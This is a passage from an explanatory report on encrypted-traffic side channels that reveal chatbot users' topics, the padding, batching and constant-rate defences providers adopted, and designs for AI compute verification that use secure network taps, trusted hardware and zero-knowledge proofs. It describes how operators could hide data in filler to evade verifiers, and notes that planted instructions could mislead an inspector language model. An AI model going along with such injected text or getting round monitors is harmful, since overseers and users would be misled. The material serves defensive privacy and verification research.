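Sending tokens in groups gives an observer fewer and vaguer measurements. A 400-token answer sent one token at a time produces 400 sizes and 399 time gaps. Sent in groups of five, it produces 80 sizes and 79 time gaps, and each size is the total for five tokens.

McDonald and Bar Or simulated batching on traffic they had already recorded. They merged messages that had arrived at the same moment, then combined every five messages into one by adding up their sizes and the gaps between them. The classifier's score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and they could not explain why batching helped so little. The score fell far more for most of the other models they tried. They concluded that batches of five or more would remove most of the risk for the models in this test, but that each service needs its own check.

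Results from live services support that caution. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus already sent an estimated 4.4 tokens per message, yet the classifiers scored 99.1% on it. Claude 3 Haiku sent about six and scored 91.2%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 and scored 83.5%. Amazon's Nova Pro sent one token at a time and scored 77.5%, the lowest of the four. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of group size because the models differ and are run by different companies, but they show that group size alone is not enough to judge a service's privacy.

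Grouping tokens makes users wait longer for text to appear. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the typical gap between messages ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model. At those speeds, groups of five tokens would appear every 0.1 to 0.26 seconds, which a reader would barely notice. Groups of 55 would appear every one to three seconds.

### Fake messages

A service can also mix in fake messages, which the user's software discards. In a simulation by McDonald and Bar Or, fake messages came at random intervals, on average twice as often as real ones, and their sizes were drawn to resemble those of real messages.

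For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the classifier's score fell from 98.1% to 93.3%. Results for other models varied widely. When classifiers used only message sizes, the score fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 Mini but did not fall for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Classifiers that used only timing lost about three to eight points on six of the eight models and almost nothing on the other two.

Fake messages double or triple the traffic but do not delay the text. McDonald and Bar Or prefer them to sending at fixed times because they think providers care more about speed and computing costs than about bandwidth. The method depends on fake messages being hard to tell from real ones. The simulation drew most fake sizes from a bell curve, which the sizes of real words don't follow exactly, so a better classifier might learn to tell the two apart.

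The tests covered padding, batching and fake messages separately, but a service could combine them. Padding and batching together would probably protect users better than either alone, though how much better is unknown. Padding mainly hides message sizes, while batching also blurs timing.

### Why a drop of a few points can matter

McDonald and Bar Or judge that Microsoft's filler weakens the attack enough that it is probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques, even though a classifier still scores 92.9%. A score that high is compatible with a low practical risk because the topic was far more common in the test than it would be on a real network.

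Suppose a classifier finds 1,000 of the test's 2,000 recordings on the topic and wrongly flags one of the roughly 2,343 unrelated ones. Its precision in the test is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. On a network where one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic, the same rates give a precision of 10.5%. If the classifier wrongly flags ten unrelated recordings instead of one, its precision in the test falls only to 99.0%, but on the network it produces ten times as many false alarms and its precision falls to 1.2%.

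McDonald and Bar Or did not project precision for traffic with filler. Two services from their main experiment, with scores close to the "before" and "after" figures, give an idea of the difference. The table assumes a million conversations, 100 of them on the topic, and shows how many of the others an observer would wrongly flag.

| Service | AUPRC | To find 5 of the 100 | To find 10 | To find 20 | To find 50 |
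|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | 97.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 430 |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft's cloud) | 93.4% | 0 | about 430 | about 1,300 | about 12,000 |

At the lower score, an observer who wants to find a fifth of the people asking about the topic also has to investigate about 1,300 others. That would be hopeless for a small group of criminals and expensive for a police force, but a government that doesn't mind false accusations might still consider it worthwhile.

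Two classifiers with the same overall score can raise very different numbers of false alarms, so results for traffic with filler might be better or worse than those in the second row. The zeros are uncertain because the test was small. The second row also shows that an observer who needs to find only five people in 100 might still do so with few mistakes. McDonald and Bar Or also work for the company whose filler they assessed. The filler probably makes mass surveillance of rare topics much harder today, but the evidence is too limited to promise any one user that it works.

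### Sending at a constant rate

Filler, grouping and fake messages all change the traffic pattern, but the pattern still depends on the answer. A stronger approach is to send messages of one size at fixed intervals. The service sends filler when the model has nothing ready, and holds text for the next message when the model produces more than fits. If the service also keeps sending until a fixed end time, an observer learns only that a conversation took place.

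This method comes from research on hiding which web pages someone visits. According to *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), an early version called BuFLO can in theory remove the differences between pages, but it more than doubles the traffic, which Liu and colleagues consider impractical. They recommend choosing filler, delays and dummy traffic together to leak as little as possible within a fixed budget, and call the complete removal of leaks the wrong objective.

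The objection may be weaker for text than for web pages, because chatbot answers are small. Sending a 1,024-byte message every 50 milliseconds uses about 20 kilobytes a second, roughly as much as a music stream. Each message has room for dozens of tokens, so text would rarely wait longer than one interval. But at that rate, a five-megabyte image made by an AI agent would take about four minutes to arrive. To avoid that delay, the agent's service would have to send much more filler all the time or leave its large downloads visible in the traffic.

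Some defences add much less traffic but offer weaker assurance. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* describes one that defeated seven known website attacks 97% of the time with less than 2% extra traffic. It also cites later classifiers that learned to overcome several kinds of traffic shaping. A defence tuned against today's attacks may fail against an observer who trains a new classifier on the defended traffic.

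NetShaper, which Amir Sabzi and colleagues published in 2024, is a compromise between these approaches. McDonald and Bar Or describe it as a system that sits on the network path, reshapes the traffic of several applications at regular intervals, and comes with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee is a form of *differential privacy*, which limits how much any observation can reveal. Let x and x′ be two streams of traffic that differ by no more than an agreed amount, M the randomised shaping, and S any set of patterns that an observer might record. Then

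Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε sets how strong the protection is, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose ε is 0.5 for a whole conversation, δ is negligible, and one conversation in 10,000 concerns a sensitive topic. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, no recording could lead the observer to put the chance that a given conversation concerns that topic above about 1.65 in 10,000. The guarantee does not depend on which classifier the observer uses, so it also covers attacks not yet invented.

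A smaller ε requires more filler or more delay. The limit also loosens as the observer watches more intervals. In the simplest calculation, the values of ε add up, so 100 intervals at 0.1 each give a total of 10 and allow a factor of about 22,000, which offers almost no protection. Even with tighter calculations, a long answer always weakens the guarantee more than a short one.

Delays can leak information too. Yan and Zhang ran into this when they designed Mirage, their 2026 defence for shared caches, which has to hide how quickly an answer starts. Suppose the first three tokens are ready after 80, 100 and 120 milliseconds, and the system holds back the first until 150. If the model keeps working in the meantime, all three tokens come out together at 150, and the sudden burst gives the delay away. Mirage instead shifts the whole answer by the same amount:

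delay = max(0, τ − t)

Here t is the time when the first token is ready and τ is the target time, 80 and 150 milliseconds in this example. The tokens leave at 150, 170 and 190 milliseconds. Versions that added less delay left differences that an attacker could still exploit, so Yan and Zhang set the target near the slow end of the normal range. Mirage deliberately preserves every gap between tokens, so an observer who classifies answers by those gaps gets the same information as before.

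### Rewording questions and varying the model's settings

Some protections change what the model produces and require no changes to the network. Pouryousef and colleagues tested two of them against the classifier that identifies which of ten models answered. Adding instructions before and after the user's question, without changing what it asked for, reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the models' temperature reduced accuracy less, to 75.0% at a temperature of 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

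These figures probably overstate the protection. The researchers trained the classifier on ordinary questions at a fixed temperature, then tested it on traffic produced under other conditions. An observer who trained on reworded questions and several temperatures might recover much of the lost accuracy. Raising the temperature did not steadily reduce accuracy, which also suggests that the classifier did poorly because the traffic was unfamiliar.

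The test was about identifying the model, and changing the temperature may do little to hide the user's topic. McDonald and Bar Or varied GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found no statistically significant change in how well they could spot the money-laundering questions. A higher temperature did help hide the medical questions in tests by Wei and colleagues, but a topic can still be detectable when the wording of the answers varies.

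Pouryousef and colleagues left padding and grouping to future work. They expect a defence to need to reshape the whole traffic profile, because sizes, timing and bursts carry overlapping information.

### What companies changed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies in June 2025 and delayed publication until November to give them time to respond. They write that they contacted 28 providers, although the 28 models they tested came from only 11. Four companies had acted by the time of publication:

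| Company | Date of the change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 |
| xAI | August 2025 |
| Mistral | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | October 2025 |

Other providers declined, for various reasons, and several never replied despite repeated attempts. McDonald and Bar Or do not name them.

OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" that contains text of random length, and Microsoft copied the idea for the models on its cloud, according to Microsoft's blog post on the research. Mistral added a similar field called "p", the name Cloudflare had used. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral all chose random filler, which added the least overhead of the protections tested, instead of making messages equal in size or sending them at a constant rate.

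The filler was still on by default in November 2026, according to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Get a model response*, which describes it as a protection against "certain side-channel attacks".

Filler protects traffic only between the point where a company adds it and the point where the recipient removes it. Zhang and colleagues found that a website built on another company's model may forward answers to its users without filler. Cloudflare sells a gateway that partly fixes this by adding filler to the answers it relays from any AI company. But the gateway adds the filler only after an answer has left the AI company's data centre, so a verifier's tap at the edge of that building would record the original sizes.

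Grouping tokens is also common, often for reasons unrelated to privacy. McDonald and Bar Or think Google, Anthropic and Alibaba probably did it to reduce the number of network messages or screen updates. In *Extended thinking*, a documentation page from October 2025, Anthropic warned developers that text might arrive in large chunks because the system processes content in batches for performance. The company said it was working on smoother delivery, at least for the model's reasoning. Smoother delivery could remove the privacy protection that grouping unintentionally provides.

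Safety filters can have a similar effect. An older Microsoft post about its cloud service announced an optional mode that runs filters alongside the answer, so text reaches the user without buffering. The default mode presumably held text back until a filter had checked it.

In Whisper Leak, the same models leaked less when Microsoft hosted them than when OpenAI did. The attack scored 98.0% on GPT-4.1 mini hosted by OpenAI and 89.7% on the same model hosted by Microsoft. For GPT-4o mini, the scores were 98.6% and 93.4%. McDonald and Bar Or do not explain the difference. Buffering might help explain it, although Microsoft's messages still carried about one token each. The choice of host made more difference than any of the three protections did in the tests on GPT-4o mini, so a verifier or regulator can't infer how private a service is from the name of its model.

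Microsoft also advised users to avoid highly sensitive topics on networks they don't trust, to choose providers that have added protections, to use a VPN and to prefer services that do not stream. A VPN encrypts traffic between the user's device and the VPN company, which makes eavesdropping harder for someone on the same Wi-Fi. The VPN's protection ends before the traffic reaches the AI company, so a tap at the data centre would record the same message sizes, though coming from the VPN's address instead of the user's. Turning off streaming does help against such a tap, because the answer is sent all at once. Its total size and the time it took remain visible, and the user has to wait for the whole answer to start reading.

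## Designs that let a verifier check traffic without reading it

Padding and batching disguise the size and timing of encrypted messages, but they don't protect text at a tap behind the gateway, where it is readable. The *Secure Gateway Device*, a design Cankaya and colleagues first published in April 2026, would sit at that point. It would process every question and answer in full but send the verifier only hashes. To check a record, the verifier would ask for the text behind a hash, and the prover would submit that text to a sealed facility, the *auditing environment*. Computers there would examine the text and release only a result in an agreed form.

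The design has to satisfy a verifier and a prover who distrust each other. The verifier needs to know that the hashes cover all the traffic, and the prover needs to know that the verifier's equipment, which handles customers' conversations and company secrets, sends out only the hashes.

### Why the two sides would not share a chip

The simplest solution would be a single monitoring chip that both sides trust, but experience in nuclear arms control is discouraging. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a warhead can measure its radiation, but the measurement may also reveal how the warhead works. Researchers have therefore tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust to take the measurement and keep the details secret.

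Cankaya reviews this history in a 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, and concludes that the researchers failed at anything more complex than extremely simple custom chips. The paper quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can weaken a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which adds no parts and is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

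Cankaya and colleagues therefore have each side supply its own processor and check the other's through optical parts simple enough for both to inspect, so the design needs no processor that both sides have to trust.

### One packet's route through the device

Suppose a server generates a few words of an answer about Portugal and sends them to the user in a packet. The packet reaches the device before the gateway encrypts it.

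The device starts with the packet's header, where the sender can freely choose some values, such as a port number or the starting number from which two computers count the bytes they exchange. A prover could hide a message in these values, so the device overwrites them. The new values must be random, and neither side may control them. Setting them all to zero would be unsafe, because an outsider who can predict the starting number may be able to hijack the connection.

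The device gets its random numbers from a *coin-flip protocol*. The prover's computer and the verifier's computer each pick a number and commit to it, so neither can change its choice after seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device writes a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the prover picks 1011 and the verifier picks 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot predict the result. The computers prepare these results in bulk so that packets do not have to wait, and both sides can watch the outgoing traffic to confirm that the device used the right ones.

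Next, the device holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because a prover could also signal by sending packets slightly early or late. Cankaya and colleagues give a window of 10 milliseconds as an example and suggest sending a fixed number of packets per connection in every window. A connection would then run at a constant rate, which is also the strongest known way to hide an answer's timing from an eavesdropper. Any benefit to users would be a side effect of stopping the prover from signalling, and the gateway could alter the timing again when it encrypts the packets.

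Finally, the device hashes the packet's content, alone or together with other packets. The packet continues to the gateway and the user, and the hash goes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.

Several AI companies now add random filler to protect users. If a server adds the filler before the packet reaches the device, the verifier cannot recompute it, and Cankaya and colleagues expect the rules to limit data of that kind. A company could probably avoid this problem by adding the filler at the gateway, after the device has hashed the packet.

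### Why the hashes leave on a schedule too

The fibre to the verifier passes through an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass with no electronics, which sends one copy of the signal to the verifier and another to the prover. The prover has its own record of the traffic, so it can recompute every hash and would notice an extra or incorrect one.

The processor that computes the hashes belongs to the verifier's side and handles readable conversations. Even if every hash is correct, the processor could leak information by varying exactly when it sends each hash or by subtly changing the light that carries it.

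The hashes therefore pass through a second device, which the prover controls. It converts the light to an electrical signal and then to new light, which removes any pattern in the original beam, and sends the hashes out on its own schedule. The prover's device could tamper with the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's processor for comparison.

The new schedule also helps protect users, because sending hashes in batches hides the timing of individual tokens if each batch spans several tokens. The verifier still learns the number of hashes, and so roughly how much traffic crossed the link.

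### Guessing the text behind a hash

Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but a verifier could guess a text, hash the guess and see whether the result matches. This would be easy if each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could hash them all once and then look up the token behind each hash.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much text a hash must cover to prevent this. They assume an attacker with a chip as fast as those that mine Bitcoin, which compute about 2 × 10¹⁴ hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ a month. If there are v possible tokens at each position, the longest sequence the attacker can fully search in a month is

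n = log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(v)

With v = 200,000, n is about 3.9 tokens. Real text is more predictable, and if only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next, n rises to about 7. The paper therefore suggests putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together, for example 100.

Ten tokens may be too few to protect stock phrases. The estimate treats all 1,000 candidates as equally likely, but a standard refusal is much easier to guess than ten arbitrary words. Today's messages also contain details that are hard to guess, such as exact times, but a future standard might remove them to save storage. Hashing 100 packets together leaves a much wider margin against guessing.

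Larger groups can expose more people's data in an audit. On a busy link, 100 consecutive packets could belong to 100 different people. If the device grouped packets in the order they passed, the prover would have to submit all those people's conversations to account for one hash.

### What happens in the auditing environment

In Cankaya's working paper, the environment is inside the prover's own facility, so sensitive data never leave the building. It contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third. An audit has six steps:

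1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice into the environment over a link that carries data in only one direction.
2. The prover supplies the matching text, a list showing which hashes belong to which request, and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each cluster hashes the text and checks that it matches.
4. Each cluster runs the declared model on the original question and checks that it gives the recorded answer.
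5. Each cluster checks whether the computation complied with the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. The result leaves through the same kind of splitter and re-timing device as the hashes.

If the check finds no problems, the output can repeat the hashes the verifier chose. If a record appears to break the rules, the output can identify its hash without including the text. A prover who cannot produce matching text fails the check outright. If the recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

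If the clusters disagree, no result leaves, but the verifier still learns something from its absence. A cluster under the verifier's control could deliberately cause disagreements, each of which would leak one bit. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate. The paper treats even a few leaked bits as potentially serious, because the clusters handle model weights, training data and customers' data.

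Arms-control researchers have built small systems of this kind. CIVET used simple hardware and software that both sides had developed to analyse detector readings from nuclear warheads, and showed inspectors only a "go" or "no-go". TRIS used custom electronics to perform a single check on a radiation measurement. An AI auditing environment would need machines powerful enough to run a large language model, and these are much harder to inspect.

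Cankaya proposes splitting the check between a small, simple computer that is trusted and a powerful machine that is not. The simple computer sends the question to the powerful machine, which runs the model without access to the answer the prover recorded, so it cannot fake a match. The simple computer then only has to compare the two results.

During a normal audit, software reads the conversations and no person does. Checking whether a model is on a list gives a definite answer, but deciding whether a conversation amounts to forbidden use often requires judgement. Cankaya suggests that another language model could make that judgement. However, the conversation might contain instructions meant to mislead that model, and a wrong verdict could make an innocent user's conversation the subject of an investigation.

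### What random checks can establish

If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is about 96% for p = 0.1% and k = 3,200. The result depends heavily on how rare the violations are:

| Share of false records | Chance of finding one with 3,200 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | about 300 |
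| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | about 3 million |

The checks cover a very small share of users' answers. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 AI chips that generates 200 million tokens a second. At an average of 1,000 tokens per answer, that is about 17 billion answers a day. A daily audit of 3,200 answers would cover about one in five million. If each hash mixed packets from 100 conversations, the audit would cover about one in 54,000.

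Sampling suits rules about what an operator does at large scale. An operator that falsified one record in a thousand would falsify about 17 million answers a day and would have little chance of escaping detection in two daily audits. A rule against dangerous uses is much harder to enforce this way, because a few hundred forbidden answers among 17 billion would almost certainly go unnoticed. Finding them would require bringing many more conversations into the environment.

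The formula also assumes that checks never fail. If a check detects only half of the violations in the sample, the 96% falls to about 80%. An inspector model that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would also flag about 32 of them in every audit of 3,200.

### Repeating a computation exactly

An audit can check a recorded answer by recomputing it only if the model produces the same answer both times. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can change one token and then all the tokens after it.

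*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that answers from Nvidia chips can be repeated bit for bit without slowing the service. The software has to avoid one class of operations whose order varies unpredictably. The operator also has to record the conditions, including the type of chip, the exact model weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and the *batch size*, which is the number of requests the chips processed together.

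A batch usually contains requests from many people, so if the prover had to store and resubmit whole batches, a check on one person's answer would bring everyone else's text into the environment. According to Cankaya, the batch size alone is enough for the check. In some set-ups the operator also has to record the length of each request in the batch, which reveals a little about other users. Software that gives the same result for any batch size, such as DeepSeek-V4's, removes the need to record the size.

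An exact match also leaves less to argue about than an approximate one, so it reduces the pressure on the prover to disclose more. But Cankaya's demonstration used a 4-billion-parameter model and an emulator that is not yet efficient. The compute needed to replay answers from the largest models is unknown.

### Trusted hardware

Another approach checks the software that handles the conversations, without recording the traffic. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area in which a chip can run a program without letting the computer's owner see the data. Gloria Z (2026) explains how it works in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The chip encrypts data before writing it to memory. When a program starts, the chip also hashes the program and signs the hash with its own secret key. Anyone who receives the signed hash can check which program is running,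 a process called *remote attestation*.

For AI monitoring, the program could enforce the rules itself by running only approved models, filtering requests and adding a summary of each computation to a log that nobody can secretly change. The verifier would inspect the program and then check that the chips were running it. Unlike the hash-based audit, this would not inherently require anyone to keep users' conversations. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use such environments to offer private AI services, so companies have a commercial reason to improve them.

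The main difficulty is trust in the hardware. Anyone who has a chip's secret key, or can certify new keys, could produce a valid attestation for a program that is not running. In a treaty between rival states, one of them might control the manufacturer. The prover would also have physical access to the chips, which the original designs were not meant to withstand, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs through side channels. Gloria Z thinks most of these problems can be fixed and recommends chip designs that anyone can inspect, but sees no settled answer to who should hold the keys. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial hardware at all.

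An attestation also covers only one program in one protected area, so the operator could run something undeclared beside it. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, whose operator secretly uses 1% of its capacity. That 1% would perform 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ in less than four months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI risk, has proposed a treaty that uses 10²⁴ operations as its strict threshold.

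Encryption inside the chip does not hide the size or timing of messages outside it. Gloria Z lists this metadata as one of the remaining leaks that could identify users, so a service running in a TEE would still need protections such as padding.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

*Zero-knowledge proofs* rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The prover convinces the verifier that it knows a w for which C(x, w) = y, without revealing w. Here C is a public computation, x and y are public values, and w contains everything private. In an audit, y could be a hash that the verifier already holds, and w could contain the question, the answer and the model's weights, so the verifier's equipment would never process a conversation.

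Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review how much computing time such proofs take. Checking a proof usually takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes far longer because the prover must account for every intermediate value in the computation. A system called zkLLM needed about 13 minutes on one AI chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Published slowdowns for answering questions range from 24 to about 1,000 times. For fine-tuning, a limited form of further training, Xia and colleagues measured slowdowns of 5,000 to 11,000 times.

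The computing power needed for proofs is falling quickly. The company Attestable reported proving 53 tokens a second in 2026 for a model with 31 billion parameters, on one chip. Even at that speed, proving every answer from the data centre that generates 200 million tokens a second would take nearly 4 million chips, about 38 times as many as the data centre has.

Random sampling reduces the computing needed for proofs. At zkLLM's speed, 30 chips could prove 3,200 passes in about a day. At Attestable's speed, one chip could prove 3,200 answers of 1,000 tokens each in about 17 hours. The largest commercial models would need more computing, but probably still only a small share of a large data centre's capacity. For the same reason, Xia and colleagues recommend committing to everything as it happens, which takes little computing, and then proving only what the verifier asks for.

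These proofs face other obstacles that may be harder to overcome than cost. They work with whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded fractions, so a proof may describe a slightly different computation from the one that produced the recorded answer. Reproducing the chip's rounding inside a proof is still an open problem, according to Cankaya. Most systems also require the prover to reveal the model's architecture, which companies often keep secret.

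A valid proof can also establish less than it seems to. Xia and colleagues cite research showing that an operator can choose weights that make most of a large model's computation trivial and still pass the check. The proof would correctly show that the declared weights produced the answer, but the model would in effect be much smaller. For a rule about how people use a model, the prover would have to prove the inspection software's conclusion as well as the model's answer.

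### What nobody has tested

Cankaya and colleagues write of their device that "empirical validation of the setup is still required". Most of its parts exist separately. The German stock exchange uses 60 specialised devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network, and researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya's team simulated header cleaning at only about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of that speed, but this is no obstacle in principle because the simulation was a simple software version. Nobody has yet combined the parts and let a hostile team attack them.

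The researchers also don't know enough about the traffic. Much of what enters and leaves an AI server, such as file transfers and maintenance sessions, has nothing to do with users' questions, and Cankaya asks how much of it a prover could realistically account for. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calls for demonstrations and pilots, starting with data centres that only answer requests. A pilot could also measure how much a stream of hashes reveals about users, since the eavesdropping experiments on chatbots used records of packets instead.

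The design also leaves the prover some hidden ways to get information out. Cankaya and colleagues hope to limit these with further work and physical monitoring of the building.

The designers also haven't settled what happens after a failed check. Like Baker and colleagues, Cankaya expects an investigation to disclose more at each step, but leaves the steps to future negotiators. None of these designs therefore limits how much of a user's conversation a dispute could reveal.

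## What more detailed records cost in privacy

How much a dispute could reveal depends on what the monitoring scheme recorded, which depends on the rule being verified. An appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes rules that can be checked with unusually little evidence. To check a cap on the number of AI chips a country owns, a verifier only has to find the chips and needs no traffic records. To check that a company runs the model it advertises, the verifier has to test a sample of declared answers but need not rule out secret computing elsewhere. Checking a ban on certain kinds of AI development can require little monitoring of ordinary chatbots, as long as the verifier can tell the chips that train models from the chips that answer users.

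### Five kinds of record

No study has tried to extract private information from a real verification log. The last column of the table therefore separates leaks that researchers measured on similar traffic from leaks only inferred from the designs.

| Record | Rules it can help check | Leak that could apply | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bandwidth cap, with no record of messages | Limits on large training runs | None of the published traffic attacks | Inference: there is no log to analyse |
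| Total traffic on a link, per hour or day | Limits on training, rough amounts of computation | Little about any one person on a busy link, more on a link with few users | Inference: experiments tested totals for single answers, not for links |
| Size and time of each packet, by connection | Which declared model answered, the broad kind of work | Topic, type of question, language, sometimes wording | Measured, mostly at the user's end and often without padding |
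| Hashes of the content | None alone, but they fix the records for a later audit | Guesses at short or standard texts, clues from the number and timing of hashes | Calculated for guessing, inferred for timing |
| Readable text in an audit | Rules about models and, in principle, about use | The text itself | No side channel needed |

Users lose the most privacy relative to the evidence gained when a scheme switches from recording totals to recording individual packets. Packet records let the verifier check which model produced an answer, but they can also be used in most of the published attacks on users.

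Hashes are hard to place on a scale from coarse to detailed. A scheme that hashes all content captures more than a packet log does but reveals much less to the verifier. Most of the privacy risk moves to the prover, who has to keep the original text.

### How much detail a verifier needs

Cankaya proposes a very detailed record that captures the tokens going into and out of the models. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the amount of computation in a training run or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch a state that cheats in secret. Such totals reveal little about what people use a model for or what data it learned from. When the rules change, inspectors could also use the detailed record to check the new ones without installing new hardware.

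Following that second argument would clearly reduce privacy, because it means collecting more than the current rule requires in case a later rule needs it. Someone who asked a harmless question this year could have it screened next year against a rule that did not exist when they asked. Cankaya asks readers to test whether token-level capture is a reasonable goal.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in capping bandwidth, because the verifier would not need to see the code, the model's weights or the data. They worked through an example based on Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained on groups of 128 chips:

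| Traffic each way for one group of 128 chips | Rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB per second |
| Training with 10,000 times less traffic | 13.1 MB per second |
| Illustrative cap | 125 KB per second |
| Running the finished model, tokens only | 85 KB per second |

The second row accounts for cheating by assuming that a developer exchanges updates 100 times less often and compresses them 100-fold. Even then, the cap would make training about 100 times slower. Newer work supports the idea. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. It also reports that Amodo, an engineering company, has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of a single tray of chips.

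The margin may be thinner than the table suggests. Cankaya and colleagues assume a chip of the same generation can produce 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a group of 128 chips would need 544 KB per second at 17 bits per token, over four times the cap. With the usual 200 bytes of formatting around each token, it would need about 51 MB per second, more than the low-traffic training run. This check is rough because it combines assumptions from two papers about different models, but it suggests the cap would work only if operators added the formatting, and any filler that protects users, outside the capped group. Scher and Thiergart expect operators could compress tokens well below 17 bits, which would reduce the bandwidth needed.

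A cap also needs exceptions. Loading the model through the capped link would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest occasionally allowing full speed, for example once every 48 hours. Images and video may also exceed the cap. One option they mention is to restrict many groups to text and watch the others more closely, so users who generate images might get less privacy than those who only exchange text.

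Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that developers might eventually spend most of their computation generating text to train models on. Capped chips could easily do this work, because it needs little more traffic than answering users does. Cankaya's case for detailed records is strong here, since a token-level record would include this text if it crossed a monitored link.

Coarse measurements of power use can also be unreliable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a verifier who reads a whole building's power use 20 times a second. If the power supply happens to suppress a narrow band of frequencies near the rhythm of the training run, the training signal disappears from the readings. Coarse records can therefore reduce privacy indirectly, because a verifier who can't rely on them has a reason to ask for more revealing evidence.

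Scher and Thiergart expect coarse readings of chip activity to reveal little about the subject of a conversation. They argue that a model answering questions about sport should look very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. This is plausible for readings averaged over many chips and users, but less so for single answers, since researchers in the traffic experiments could often tell one kind of question from another.

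### Rules for the process instead of the conversation

Gloria Z thinks that privacy and enforcement need not conflict, and that eroding personal privacy for the sake of AI governance would be one of the worst ways for that governance to fail. In a trusted execution environment, approved software would filter and log every request, and the verifier would check only that the chips ran that software.

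Software would still read every conversation, whereas an audit based on hashes would open only a tiny sample. In the data centre that produces about 17 billion answers a day, a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 1.7 million a day. Gloria Z proposes sending flagged text to a second private AI system, which would decide what to do. Scher and Thiergart, who describe a similar filter, suggest that a multinational committee could inspect flagged text on computers without an outside connection. They acknowledge that checking these cases without leaking sensitive information may be difficult.

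Scher and Thiergart note that a ban on all cybersecurity content may be easier to enforce than a ban on using AI for attacks. But the broader ban would also restrict students, journalists and people who defend networks.

The two proposals conflict over who may inspect the filter. Scher and Thiergart want to hide its workings from the monitored country so that the operator can't learn how to get around it. Gloria Z wants software that anyone can examine, because protected hardware can show which program is running but not whether that program respects privacy. A secret filter could search for political dissent as easily as for cyberattacks, and users would have no way to find out.

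Caps and totals could make cheating on a training limit slow and expensive. Token-level records would add certainty but greatly reduce privacy. Caps and totals are of almost no help in enforcing a rule about use, so governments would have to either filter every conversation as it happens or keep every conversation so that someone can check a few.

### Where users and verifiers want the same thing

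Limiting how much the traffic can vary helps both the verifier and users. The operator has less room to hide messages in the traffic, and eavesdroppers can learn less about users from it.

The clearest example is timing, because the gateway device would release packets on a fixed schedule. If the gateway kept that schedule when it encrypted the packets, an eavesdropper would no longer see the timing of the tokens. The verifier wouldn't see it either, because the hashes leave on their own schedule. Cankaya and colleagues expect the opening and closing of connections to remain visible despite both schedules, and these could show roughly how long an answer took. The fixed schedule also doesn't hide packet sizes.

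Privacy and verification conflict over message sizes because the verifier can't recompute in an audit the random filler that protects users. An operator could pretend to choose the filler at random while using it to send hidden data. If the filler's length can be anything from 0 to 48 characters, it can carry log₂ 49, or about 5.6, bits per message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's answers when the verifier can repeat the computation only approximately. They consider this the largest hidden channel left in their design, but unchecked filler could carry more than 50 times as much per message as the answers could per token.

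Cankaya and colleagues do not discuss the filler chatbot companies add, so the conflict is an inference from their design. They plan to set unused padding bits in the network's packet headers to zero. Random filler would fall into the same category as the precise timestamps and chip temperatures they expect rules to limit.

There seem to be three ways out, none of which anyone has tested:

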